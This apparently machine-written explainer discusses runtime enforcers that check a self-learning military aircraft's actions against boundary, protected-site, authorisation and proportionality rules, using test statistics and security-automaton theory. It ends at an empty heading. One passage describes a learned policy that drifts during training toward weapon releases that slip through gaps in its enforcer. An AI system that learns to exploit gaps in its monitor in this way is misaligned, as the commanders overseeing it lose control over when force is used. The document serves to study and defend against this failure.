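# Enforcing rule compliance at execution time in self-learning military machines

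## Self-learning military machines and the rules they must follow

A self-learning military machine is an aircraft, vehicle, vessel or weapon that learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Its developers choose the training goal and the situations in which it practises. Nobody writes down what it will do in each situation it may later meet, so nobody can tell from its instructions whether it will respect a border, an order or the law of war. One response is runtime enforcement, in which a separate component, the enforcer, checks every action the machine is about to take and blocks, changes or replaces any that would break a rule.

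Self-learning machines already fly fighter aircraft in trials. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has let its AI agents control a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026). The agents had accumulated millions of flight hours in simulation, where they learned as their actions were continuously evaluated against defined objectives.

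### From sensor to action

Any machine that acts without a person at the controls runs in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to choose an action, and actuators (motors, control surfaces, release mechanisms) carry it out. The action changes the situation, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. In a self-learning machine, the software that chooses the action is a learned policy, which is a trained function that takes in the measurements and outputs a proposed action.

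Lockheed Martin described such a loop on the X-62, a US Air Force test aircraft, in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). An infrared pod tracked a live T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the tracking data to steer the X-62 into position for an intercept. It did so 27 times in eight flights, with a safety pilot aboard. New Atlas explained in *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* that such test flights typically use simulated sensor data because real data is often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy. In the field, a learned policy and its enforcer therefore both work from estimates of the situation, which may be wrong.

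The enforcer sits between the learned policy and the actuators. Its monitor checks whether the action proposed by the policy would break a rule, given the best available estimate of the situation (position, speed, time, messages received). The enforcer passes a permissible action through unchanged and replaces any other with a fallback, such as turning away or holding fire. Some enforcers instead alter the proposed action just enough to make it permissible. In symbols, the learned policy π maps an observation o to a proposed action a = π(o), and the enforcer E maps a and the estimated situation s to the action the machine performs, E(a, s). Whenever a breaks no rule, E(a, s) = a.

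Enforcement at execution time works only if every command from the learned policy must pass through the enforcer to reach the actuators, and if neither the policy nor its training can rewrite the enforcer. A natural place for the check is an interface like the one on the F-16s that the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) has been testing with the Air Force. An added kit connects an AI agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems without changing the core software, and the pilot can flip a switch to take back control. This human override depends on the pilot noticing a problem and reacting, whereas an enforcer at the same interface would check each command before it reached the controls.

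Learning and autonomy are separate properties, although public debate often conflates them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Sensor readings that match a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, trigger the strike. A mine meets this definition even though it does not learn, while a learned policy may only steer an aircraft and leave every decision to fire to a person. Enforcement matters most when a weapon has both properties, because the user of an autonomous weapon already does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and a trained function in the loop makes this even harder to foresee.

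### Frozen policies and learning in service

Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the learned policy until its actions score well. Developers can then freeze those numbers so that the policy remains the same function after approval. Earlier test results still describe the frozen policy, but it can surprise its users because a battlefield will present inputs that the training never contained.

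Learning in service removes that constancy. It includes any change to the learned policy after approval and deployment, whether the machine adjusts its own parameters during a mission or technicians retrain it at base and load the new version. Between missions, people can select the data and examine the new version before it is used, but they have little chance to do either during a mission. The ICRC says machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation could affect the weapon's legality, because users may be unable to understand or predict its output, and the resulting lack of control could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

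The French Defense Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) classifies weapons by whether they can change the rules they operate under. The committee, which advises the minister of the armed forces, reserves the name "lethal autonomous weapon system" for a weapon whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond a determined framework of use. The weapon must also be able to compute decisions to act without any assessment of the situation by human command.

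A "partially autonomous lethal weapon system" may also identify, intercept and engage targets by computation, but only as a task that commanders assign after assessing the situation themselves, within limits of time and space and under conditions. It must also include technical safeguards or intrinsic characteristics that prevent failures and misuse, and that stop commanders from giving up their duty to assess the situation and report on it. The committee wanted France to refuse fully autonomous weapons and to allow partially autonomous ones under conditions. It classed an underwater mine, in which a sensor triggers one fixed reaction, as merely automated, a lower category, although the ICRC counts mines as autonomous. Anyone comparing national positions has to check which definition each one uses.

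In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) addressed the objection that, by defining full autonomy so extremely, the scheme he co-authored lets France renounce a weapon nobody wanted and makes the realistic ones respectable. He called the concern legitimate, but replied that autonomy comes in degrees and that a partially autonomous weapon must still meet a list of criteria before it can be considered acceptable. The strength of this reply depends on the criteria.

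The French line is useful to engineers, though, because the committee held that maintaining the line requires technical and organisational safeguards and cannot depend solely on people using the weapon properly. An enforcer that keeps the mission's rules outside the learned policy is one such safeguard, because further training can then change what the machine proposes but not what it is allowed to do.

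The committee was less firm about learning during a mission. It warned that a system learning without appropriate control could behave in unwanted ways outside its intended use, and it suggested keeping machine learning off-line so that people retain control over the data and over changes to the system. In its formal guideline, however, it recommended only that the conditions for learning during a mission be clearly specified. Jeangène Vilmer's summary is stricter. He wrote that what a weapon learns during a mission should not be used to program new tasks without human involvement. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), is closer to his version. Under this draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

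### Physical limits, orders and law

The rules an enforcer might check come from different sources and take different kinds of knowledge to check. Some are physical limits on how a machine moves, such as a minimum altitude, a top speed, a boundary on the map, or a minimum distance from other aircraft. Engineers can write these limits as numbers, and instruments can measure the quantities involved.

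Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and how it may use force. They change from one mission to the next and can be stricter than the law. A commander might forbid strikes after dark or reserve each decision to fire for headquarters. The French committee wanted the command to set a framework for every mission of a partially autonomous weapon, covering the target, the limits of space and time, the rules of engagement and other constraints. It also wanted the weapon never to be able to depart from that framework unless the chain of command intervenes.

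International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies whatever a force's own orders say. States agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the existing principles already cover such weapons. Three of them matter most here, and Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, give their content:

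- Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against military objectives, and never against civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are surrendering, wounded or sick.
- Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to expect from it are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and require the attack to stop if the target turns out not to be military or the harm excessive.

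The facts that determine how these principles apply can change within hours. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus could look the same to a sensor throughout.

IHL places its obligations on people, and the ICRC insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process. Bruun and her co-authors found that states broadly agree that commanders may rely on autonomous functions for part of this work but still dispute how much. Under any of these positions, an enforcer can help a commander comply, but the duty stays with the commander.

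Enforcement at execution time could still help considerably. According to the ICRC, anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must ensure in advance that any strike it might carry out, anywhere and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this assessment is possible only if strict constraints limit the number of potential outcomes. If an enforcer reliably upholds a constraint, the commander no longer has to assess the strikes that the constraint rules out.

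### A patrol aircraft with four rules

Take a fictional uncrewed aircraft that patrols a stretch of coast. It carries cameras, an infrared sensor, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link to a human operator and a small number of guided weapons. Its learned policy comes from trial and error in a simulator, and the developers froze it before approval. The policy proposes headings, speeds and altitudes, and from time to time it proposes a weapon release. Four rules apply:

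- **R1:** The aircraft stays inside the mission boundary.
- **R2:** The aircraft releases no weapon within a set distance of a listed protected site, such as a hospital.
- **R3:** The aircraft releases no weapon without a current human authorisation.
- **R4:** Expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage.

R1 is a physical limit. R3 is a rule of engagement, and its word "current" matters because an operator may withdraw an authorisation or let it lapse. R2 is also an order of the force, but it serves the principle of distinction by turning part of that principle into a list and a distance. R4 restates proportionality almost word for word. To apply it, someone has to estimate the future harm and the military gain, then judge whether the harm is out of proportion.

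The rules also differ in what the enforcer must do when it refuses a command. Under R2, R3 and R4, it can hold fire, and the weapon stays where it is. Under R1, an aircraft that receives no new steering command keeps moving towards the boundary, so the enforcer has to supply a turn while there is still enough room to complete it.

### Where a rule can act

A rule such as R2 can influence the patrol aircraft at three points in its lifetime. During training, the developers can subtract points from the policy's score for every simulated release too close to a protected site. Training adjusts the policy towards higher scores, so such releases become rarer. But the penalty is only one part of the score. If hitting targets adds many points and a breach subtracts few, a policy that occasionally breaks R2 may score better than one that never does.

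Evaluators test the finished policy by running it through scenarios and counting the breaches, but the count covers only the scenarios they thought to run. Lawyers also carry out the review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties before a new weapon enters use. At execution, the enforcer compares each proposed weapon release with the list of sites, regardless of what the training produced or the tests covered.

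Enforcing rules at execution time also allows for information that arrives after training. If a field hospital opens overnight, the commander can add it to the list before the morning patrol without retraining the policy. R3 depends entirely on enforcement at execution time, because the authorisation for a particular strike does not exist until an operator gives it during the mission. Training can teach a policy to wait for authorisation, and testers can confirm that it usually does, but only a check at the time of the strike can establish whether authorisation has been given and is still in force.

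## How enforcement during operation differs from testing before deployment

If the patrol aircraft's policy waits for authorisation in all of 1,000 simulated strikes, testers can estimate how often it would break R3 in similar strikes. The enforcer doesn't need that estimate because it checks only the release currently being proposed.

Applying test results to a real mission requires an inference. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and divides the case for trusting a fielded system into claims, evidence and an argument connecting the two. Testers collect the evidence from one version of the system, under certain conditions, at the points they chose to sample. The argument has to justify applying that evidence to the system in the field. Enforcement during operation shortens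 the argument because the enforcer checks the field situation directly, although someone must still show that the enforcer works.

### What a clean test record is worth

Let p be the unknown probability that a machine breaks a rule in one trial, and let the trials be independent of one another. The chance of seeing no violation in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

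(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule works equally well for hours of operation if violations occur at a constant rate.

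A small number of tests can't rule out a high failure rate. Even if all 27 of the X-62's intercepts count as independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Failures during testing increase the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of episodes needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a learned policy for a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, and 306 with ten.

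A weapon needs a breach rate far below 5%. If the force tolerates one breach of R2 per million flight hours, setting 3/n equal to one in a million gives n = 3 million hours without a breach. A single aircraft would need about 340 years of nonstop flight to reach that total, and a hundred aircraft would need nearly three and a half years. One breach during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

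Butler and Finelli at NASA did this kind of calculation for flight-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Fixing bugs as they turn up may also take too long to meet a reliability target. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

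Simulators partly solve this problem because they run in parallel and faster than real time. Saab's agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours in training alone, so another 3 million for testing are feasible. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. Testers must still show that breaches are no more frequent over a real coast, and at a rate of one breach per million hours, real-world evidence for that is as scarce as real flight hours.

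The bound also depends on the trials being independent. A thousand hours over the same harbour in the same weather provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Richard and colleagues point out that correlated errors make testers underestimate their uncertainty, even when their estimate of the rate remains usable.

### The same target with an enforcer

Now put an enforcer between the policy and the weapon. Let r be the rate at which the policy proposes releases that R2 forbids, and m the probability that the enforcer misses such a proposal. Breaches then occur at the rate r × m. If the policy proposes a forbidden release once per 100 hours, r is 0.01 per hour, and the target of one breach per million hours requires

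0.01 × m ≤ 0.000001, which gives m ≤ 0.0001

The enforcer may therefore miss at most one forbidden release in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 challenge trials without a miss would support that figure. In each trial, testers send the enforcer a forbidden command with the sensor data that would accompany it in flight, and check whether the enforcer refuses. At one minute each, the trials would take 500 hours, or about three weeks.

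If testers flew the aircraft and waited for the policy to propose 30,000 forbidden releases, at one per 100 hours, they would need 3 million hours, the same as before. Testing is faster only because testers stage these proposals instead of waiting for them, so how far the results can be trusted depends on how closely the staged challenges resemble real ones.

Testers also need evidence for the proposal rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a rule for combining two such bounds: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". With 95% confidence in each figure, the testers can have only 90% confidence in the product. To reach 95% overall, they could require 97.5% for each part. That takes about 37,000 clean challenge trials for the enforcer and, for the policy, a record such as ten forbidden proposals in roughly 1,840 hours, or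 eleven weeks of continuous flying. The total is still far less than 340 years.

### Where the multiplication fails

Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to support failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 by random testing, so the enforcer's target is already at the limit of what such testing can support. They require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that testers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The first condition is hard to meet with staged challenges, because someone has to guess which forbidden releases the policy will propose and in what circumstances.

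*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a clean test record may only mean that the procedure generating the test cases never produces the inputs on which the system fails. Running the same procedure for longer cannot rule this out. Doing so requires a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the enforcer's code or challenges from an independent team.

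The calculation also assumes that the enforcer's misses are unrelated to what the policy proposes. Engineers have long faced this problem in systems that run two separately written programs side by side. Some situations are difficult for any program, so when one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore warn against claiming a failure rate of one in a million for two programs that each fail once in 1,000. Butler and Finelli argue that at very low failure rates, no experiment can establish that the programs fail independently.

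On the patrol aircraft, both components may rely on the same satellite-navigation receiver. Jamming could cause the policy to misplace its target and the enforcer to mismeasure the distance to the hospital. Suppose the enforcer misses one in ten forbidden releases under jamming and none otherwise. If one in 1,000 staged challenges includes jamming, the average miss rate is one in 10,000, as required. But if jamming also causes nearly all of the policy's forbidden proposals, the enforcer misses about one in ten of them, and breaches occur about once per 1,000 hours, a thousand times too often.

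The breach rate can rise further if the policy learns with the enforcer in place. If the enforcer's position estimate lags in steep turns, for example, some forbidden releases get through. Training rewards hits and does not penalise breaches that the enforcer misses. A blocked release earns nothing, but a forbidden release in a steep turn sometimes earns points, so training moves the policy towards releasing weapons in steep turns. This can happen without any intention to evade the enforcer. If half of the policy's forbidden proposals eventually pass, the aircraft commits a breach every 200 hours. The enforcer is still the software that completed 30,000 trials without a failure, but those trials no longer resemble what the policy proposes.

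Freezing the policy stops this drift in service. But if the developers trained the policy with the enforcer running, it may already have learned to use gaps in the enforcer, and freezing does not close them. Testers can look for such gaps by testing the enforcer on commands that the final policy proposes and by deliberately searching for forbidden commands that the enforcer allows.

Littlewood and Rushby propose another way to justify the multiplication: build a monitor so simple that it may have no faults at all, which they call "possibly perfect". The probability that the whole system fails on a given occasion is then at most the probability that the complex component fails, multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any fault. This holds even when some situations are harder than others, because whether the monitor contains a fault does not vary from one situation to the next. In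 their example, the complex component fails once in 1,000 times and the monitor has a one-in-100 chance of containing a fault, which gives one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes common to both, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor, for a total of about two in 100,000.

One step of their proof assumes that a fault in the monitor has no bearing on whether the complex component will fail. That is reasonable for components that engineers build separately, but it can fail for a learned policy, because training against the monitor makes forbidden proposals more frequent when the monitor has faults to exploit. The remedy is still consistent with their recommendation, since training cannot exploit a monitor that has no faults.

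### How test evidence goes out of date

Every figure so far applies to one version of the machine in one set of conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats both the version and the conditions as part of the context of a test record, so retraining changes the context, as does a new city or season. Assessors tend either to reuse the old record in full or to discard it. The paper works out how much the record should count when there is good but uncertain reason to think that the new conditions are no worse.

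One example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer with unchanged software. Dangerous scenarios make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no riskier. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000 in either season. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that figure to about 89.9%. Roughly 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it by the same amount, so each winter scenario counted for about an eighth as much as a summer one.

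That case is favourable because the software stayed the same and the conditions became easier, whereas an opponent in war tries to make them harder, for example with decoys and jamming. The researchers left changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work. If a policy has been retrained and thousands of its numbers have changed, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence, before any testing, that it is no worse than the old one.

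Test evidence can also go out of date without a declared change to the system. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains a picture of shipping across successive naval watches and stores its own inferences along with its observations. These stored records affect its later behaviour, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Their review covers agents that plan and advise in command and control, and excludes simpler learned systems. A frozen flight policy that keeps no memory between missions would not have this problem, but an enforcer with a stored map or target list would.

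They recommend stating the conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One method they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically feed it a sample of live mission inputs, so that assessors can see how far the fielded system has diverged.

Statisticians have begun to design tests whose results can expire. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) deals with a controller whose commands pass through a safety filter, which is a kind of enforcer. The method keeps a running bound on how much the risk may have grown since certification. Once that bound exceeds the slack left in the certificate, the certificate no longer supports deployment. New tests run in parallel on recent data so that a replacement certificate may be ready.

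*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) requires each new version of a policy to pass its own test before promotion. The test continues until an upper bound on the version's expected safety cost falls below a limit or the data budget runs out, and each test has its own permitted probability of error. Budgeting the error across tests matters for a machine with many updates. If every test had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe version and developers submitted 20 unsafe versions, the chance of approving at least one would be 64%.

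An enforcer reduces the effect of retraining but does not eliminate it. The list of sites and the distance in R2 still apply whatever the new policy proposes, and an analysis of the enforcer's code remains valid, but testers have to measure the proposal rate again. If the retrained policy proposes a forbidden release every hour instead of every 100 hours, the enforcer must miss no more than one in a million, and the testers need 3 million challenge trials instead of 30,000. A log of refused commands would help them notice such a rise early. Retraining may also call for a new legal review.

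### Testing the enforcer itself

Enforcement shifts much of the testing from the policy to the enforcer, its sensors and its fallback. Testers have to check the whole path from detection to action. Littlewood and Rushby recount how two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Similarly, an enforcer can correctly detect a breach but fail to prevent it because its refusal never reaches the weapon.

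Sensor errors limit how well any enforcer can work, so challenge trials need realistic sensor data as well as forbidden commands. The fallback also needs its own trials. A turn away from the mission boundary must work at every speed and altitude the policy can reach, and it must not cause a collision with another aircraft. Holding fire is mechanically easy and protects a nearby hospital, but it can leave friendly troops without support.

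This makes unnecessary interventions a safety question as well as a nuisance. Littlewood and Rushby point out that they are no less frequent when real danger is rare, because the monitor runs all the time. According to Butler and Finelli, a digital flight-control system runs at ten cycles per second or more. An enforcer that checks R1 ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in 10,000 were an unnecessary intervention, the aircraft would swerve three or four times an hour for no reason. An error rate that was acceptable for missed weapon releases would make the aircraft unusable. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers suppressed the separate fuel warning to avoid false alarms.

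Unnecessary interventions are hard to count because intervening changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, assessors can usually tell from the outcome whether that was right. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that the car needed to brake, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation with assumptions of its own.

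Salako and Muhammad's worked example has 50,000 monitor decisions, with two missed interventions and two unnecessary ones. A log that recorded only four failures, without their types, would not distinguish a collision risk from a needless stop. They show that such coarse records can lead even assessors who try to be cautious to make dangerously optimistic claims. The patrol aircraft's log should therefore include the proposed command, the sensor data, the monitor's decision and the reason for it.

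### Scoring lawful behaviour before deployment

So far the tests have counted breaches of rules with a clear yes or no. Military testers also want to measure whether an autonomous weapon behaves lawfully and ethically in general, which includes questions of proportionality like R4. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the Department of Defense (2025) issued a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems. Its testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

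DARPA (2024) is funding an attempt to develop numerical ethical benchmarks through a programme called ASIMOV, which builds no weapons. It has contracted seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to act in it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

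The most concrete scheme comes from Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, a DARPA-funded team led from Georgia Tech. Their paper *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes "autonomous readiness levels", each with a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethical capabilities beyond the law. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal. A 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that baseline. The letter A, for example, marks a weapon that deliberately acts to reduce civilian harm further than the law requires. A weapon receives a score for each of the five US principles for military AI, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* lists as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

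The score is based on three assessments. Before any simulation begins, evaluators rate the ethical difficulty of the mission, and they use design documents and earlier test results to rate the weapon's capabilities. They then simulate many variants of the mission and rate what the weapon does in each. In the team's example, an uncrewed aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The evaluators break the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller and smaller claims, until observations from the simulation can support each one.

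The paper describes a method still in development and reports no scores for an actual weapon. One difficulty will be combining scores across variants, because a good average must not hide a single unlawful strike on the hospital, even if the weapon protects civilians in the other 99 variants. The rule of three also applies here, so after 1,000 independent variants without an unlawful strike, the true rate could still be three in 1,000. That estimate holds only for missions like the simulated one.

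Scoring has an advantage over enforcement when a rule calls for judgement. Lawyers can spend a day arguing over whether the expected harm in one simulated strike was excessive, while an enforcer has a fraction of a second to decide. At a Red Cross conference, Conroy (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024) asked for test scenarios that include such legal factors. She also argued that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, using limited systems that did exactly as asked. A compliance score for the machine would not capture such harm, and an enforcer would prevent it only if its rules prohibited the planned strike.

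### The two methods compared

The table uses the patrol aircraft's rules as examples. An enforcer's entries assume that every command passes through it.

| Question | Testing before deployment | Enforcement during operation |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the policy propose a forbidden action? | Can bound the rate for conditions like those in the test, at about 3/n after n clean, independent trials | Can count the proposals it refuses, but not the ones it misses |
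| Is this particular release forbidden? | Cannot show | Can decide under R2 and R3, as far as its data are correct |
| Are breaches rarer than one per million hours? | Needs about 3 million clean hours for the policy alone | Can bring the rate down, but only challenge trials can show by how much |
| What if a hospital opens or an operator withdraws permission? | Cannot cover facts that do not yet exist | Can apply the change once it reaches the enforcer |
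| What if developers retrain the policy? | Old results lose much of their weight | The rules stay in force, but the miss rate may change with the new proposals |
| Is the expected harm excessive, as in R4? | Experts can judge simulated cases at length | Can at most apply a simpler rule in place of the judgement |
| Does the fallback work, and was it necessary? | Can show this for staged cases, partly by reconstructing what would have happened | Cannot show either, because the enforcer's own action changes the outcome |

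## Which rules can be enforced, and how law becomes a machine check

An enforcer can decide R2 and R3 directly, but for R4, the proportionality rule, it can at most apply a simpler rule in place of the judgement. The difference depends partly on a rule's form, which determines whether anyone watching the machine could stop a breach in time, and partly on its wording, which someone must turn into quantities that a computer can evaluate.

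### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists describe a machine's behaviour as a trace, the sequence of steps it takes. One trace of the patrol aircraft might begin: take off, turn north, receive authorisation, release weapon. A rule divides all possible traces into those it allows and those it forbids.

A safety property is a rule that something must never happen. Every violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing the machine does later can repair it. Formally, let P be the set of allowed traces. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in P. R3 is a safety property because once the aircraft has released a weapon without authorisation, a later authorisation doesn't undo the breach.

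A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, so any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. "Report every strike to headquarters" is a liveness property if it has no deadline. However long the aircraft has been silent, it might still report, so an enforcer can never identify a violation. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes the rule a safety property, because an enforcer can detect a violation once ten minutes have passed without a report.

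*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program step by step and stopping it just before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism has information about what the program has done, but not about what it will do or could have done instead. The missing information about alternatives matters for the law of targeting.

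### Automata that halt, suppress and insert

Schneider modelled such a mechanism as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a list of the steps it accepts in each. His simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts every step. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", where it does not accept sending a message. If the program then tries to send one, the mechanism halts the program.

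Halting is a poor response for an aircraft in flight. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gave the monitor more ways to respond. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. A suppression automaton can hold fire by dropping the command to shoot. Replacing a steering command with a turn away from the boundary requires an edit automaton, because it must drop one command and insert another.

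They judged these monitors by two standards. A monitor is sound if every output it releases obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves lawful behaviour unchanged, or at least preserves its meaning. A monitor can trivially meet one standard alone, soundness by blocking all output or transparency by permitting all of it.

Ligatti and colleagues showed that even an edit automaton, despite its extra powers, can enforce only safety properties if it must pass each lawful action before it sees the next and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. If the monitor may hold actions back, it can enforce any property of finite traces. It suppresses all actions until the sequence becomes lawful, then releases the whole sequence. In their example, a customer must pay for any apples taken, so the automaton withholds the taking until the customer pays, then emits both actions together.

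Delaying a command rarely works on an aircraft. A steering command delayed by five seconds produces a different manoeuvre, and a weapon held until authorisation arrives may strike where the target no longer is. The enforcer for R3 should therefore discard an unauthorised release and let the policy propose a new one.

Later theory deals with controllers that must produce an output in every cycle. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), the enforcer can only edit inputs and outputs, and must do so immediately and only when necessary. It may not block, delay or suppress them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) also lets the enforcer insert an action between cycles if the system has not produced a required one in time. R1 needs this kind of enforcer to insert its turn in time.

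### R3 as a small automaton

If each authorisation covers one release at one named target and lapses after 60 seconds, two states are enough for R3. Steering and other commands don't change the state.

| State | Event | Enforcer's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | Operator authorises a target | Records target and time | Authorised |
| No authorisation | Policy proposes a release | Refuses | No authorisation |
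| Authorised | Policy proposes a release at the named target | Permits | No authorisation |
| Authorised | Policy proposes a release at another target | Refuses | Authorised |
| Authorised | Withdrawal arrives, or 60 seconds pass | Cancels the authorisation | No authorisation |

In a permitted trace, the operator authorises the target at 10:00:00, the aircraft turns towards it at 10:00:20, and the policy proposes releasing the weapon at 10:00:40. The automaton is in the state "authorised", so the release goes ahead. A second release at 10:00:45 would need a new authorisation.

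In a refused trace, the operator also authorises the target at 10:00:00 but withdraws permission at 10:00:30. The automaton returns to "no authorisation", so when the policy proposes the release at 10:00:40, the enforcer holds fire.

The enforcer can prevent some events in the table, such as a release, but can only observe others, such as a withdrawal or the passing of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this distinction between controllable and merely observable events into the theory. It compares two rules for a computer system. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until the time is up. The other requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce that rule, because halting delivers nothing and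 doesn't stop time from passing.

R3 resembles the login rule, while "Land within 20 minutes of losing the radio link" resembles the delivery rule. An enforcer that can insert steering commands might still uphold the landing rule if it takes over with enough time left to land.

### What must be true outside the automaton

An automaton can guarantee how an aircraft behaves only if every command passes through the enforcer and the policy can't tamper with the enforcer. Three further conditions depend on the rule.

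The enforcer must be able to observe the facts a rule depends on. If the operator sends a withdrawal at 10:00:39 and it arrives at 10:00:41, the enforcer will still permit a release at 10:00:40, because it can only check whether it has received an authorisation and no withdrawal. Each authorisation lapses after 60 seconds, which keeps this gap small even if jamming blocks the withdrawal completely. A shorter limit would narrow the gap further but would require the operator to renew authorisations more often.

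The monitor must also act before the violation becomes unavoidable. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees needs about a kilometre to turn parallel to a boundary straight ahead. An enforcer that checked ten times a second whether the next position was still inside would intervene only about ten metres before the line. R1 therefore needs a stricter working version that forbids any combination of position, speed and heading from which no available turn keeps the aircraft inside. Shields compute these combinations in advance.

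For weapons, the last useful moment for a check is usually the release itself. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) uses the term "execution moment" for the point after which nobody can undo a decision to use force, such as the launch of a weapon that cannot be recalled. If a hospital is added to the list two seconds after that moment, it is too late to enforce R2.

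Finally, the enforcer needs a lawful fallback. Prohibitions are easy to combine: if R2, R3 and R4 each forbid certain releases, the enforcer permits only those that none of them forbids, and holding fire satisfies all three. Schneider showed that halting mechanisms combine in this way in general. A substituted action, such as the turn away from the boundary, may break another rule, so designers have to check each one against all the other rules.

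### How much judgement each rule needs

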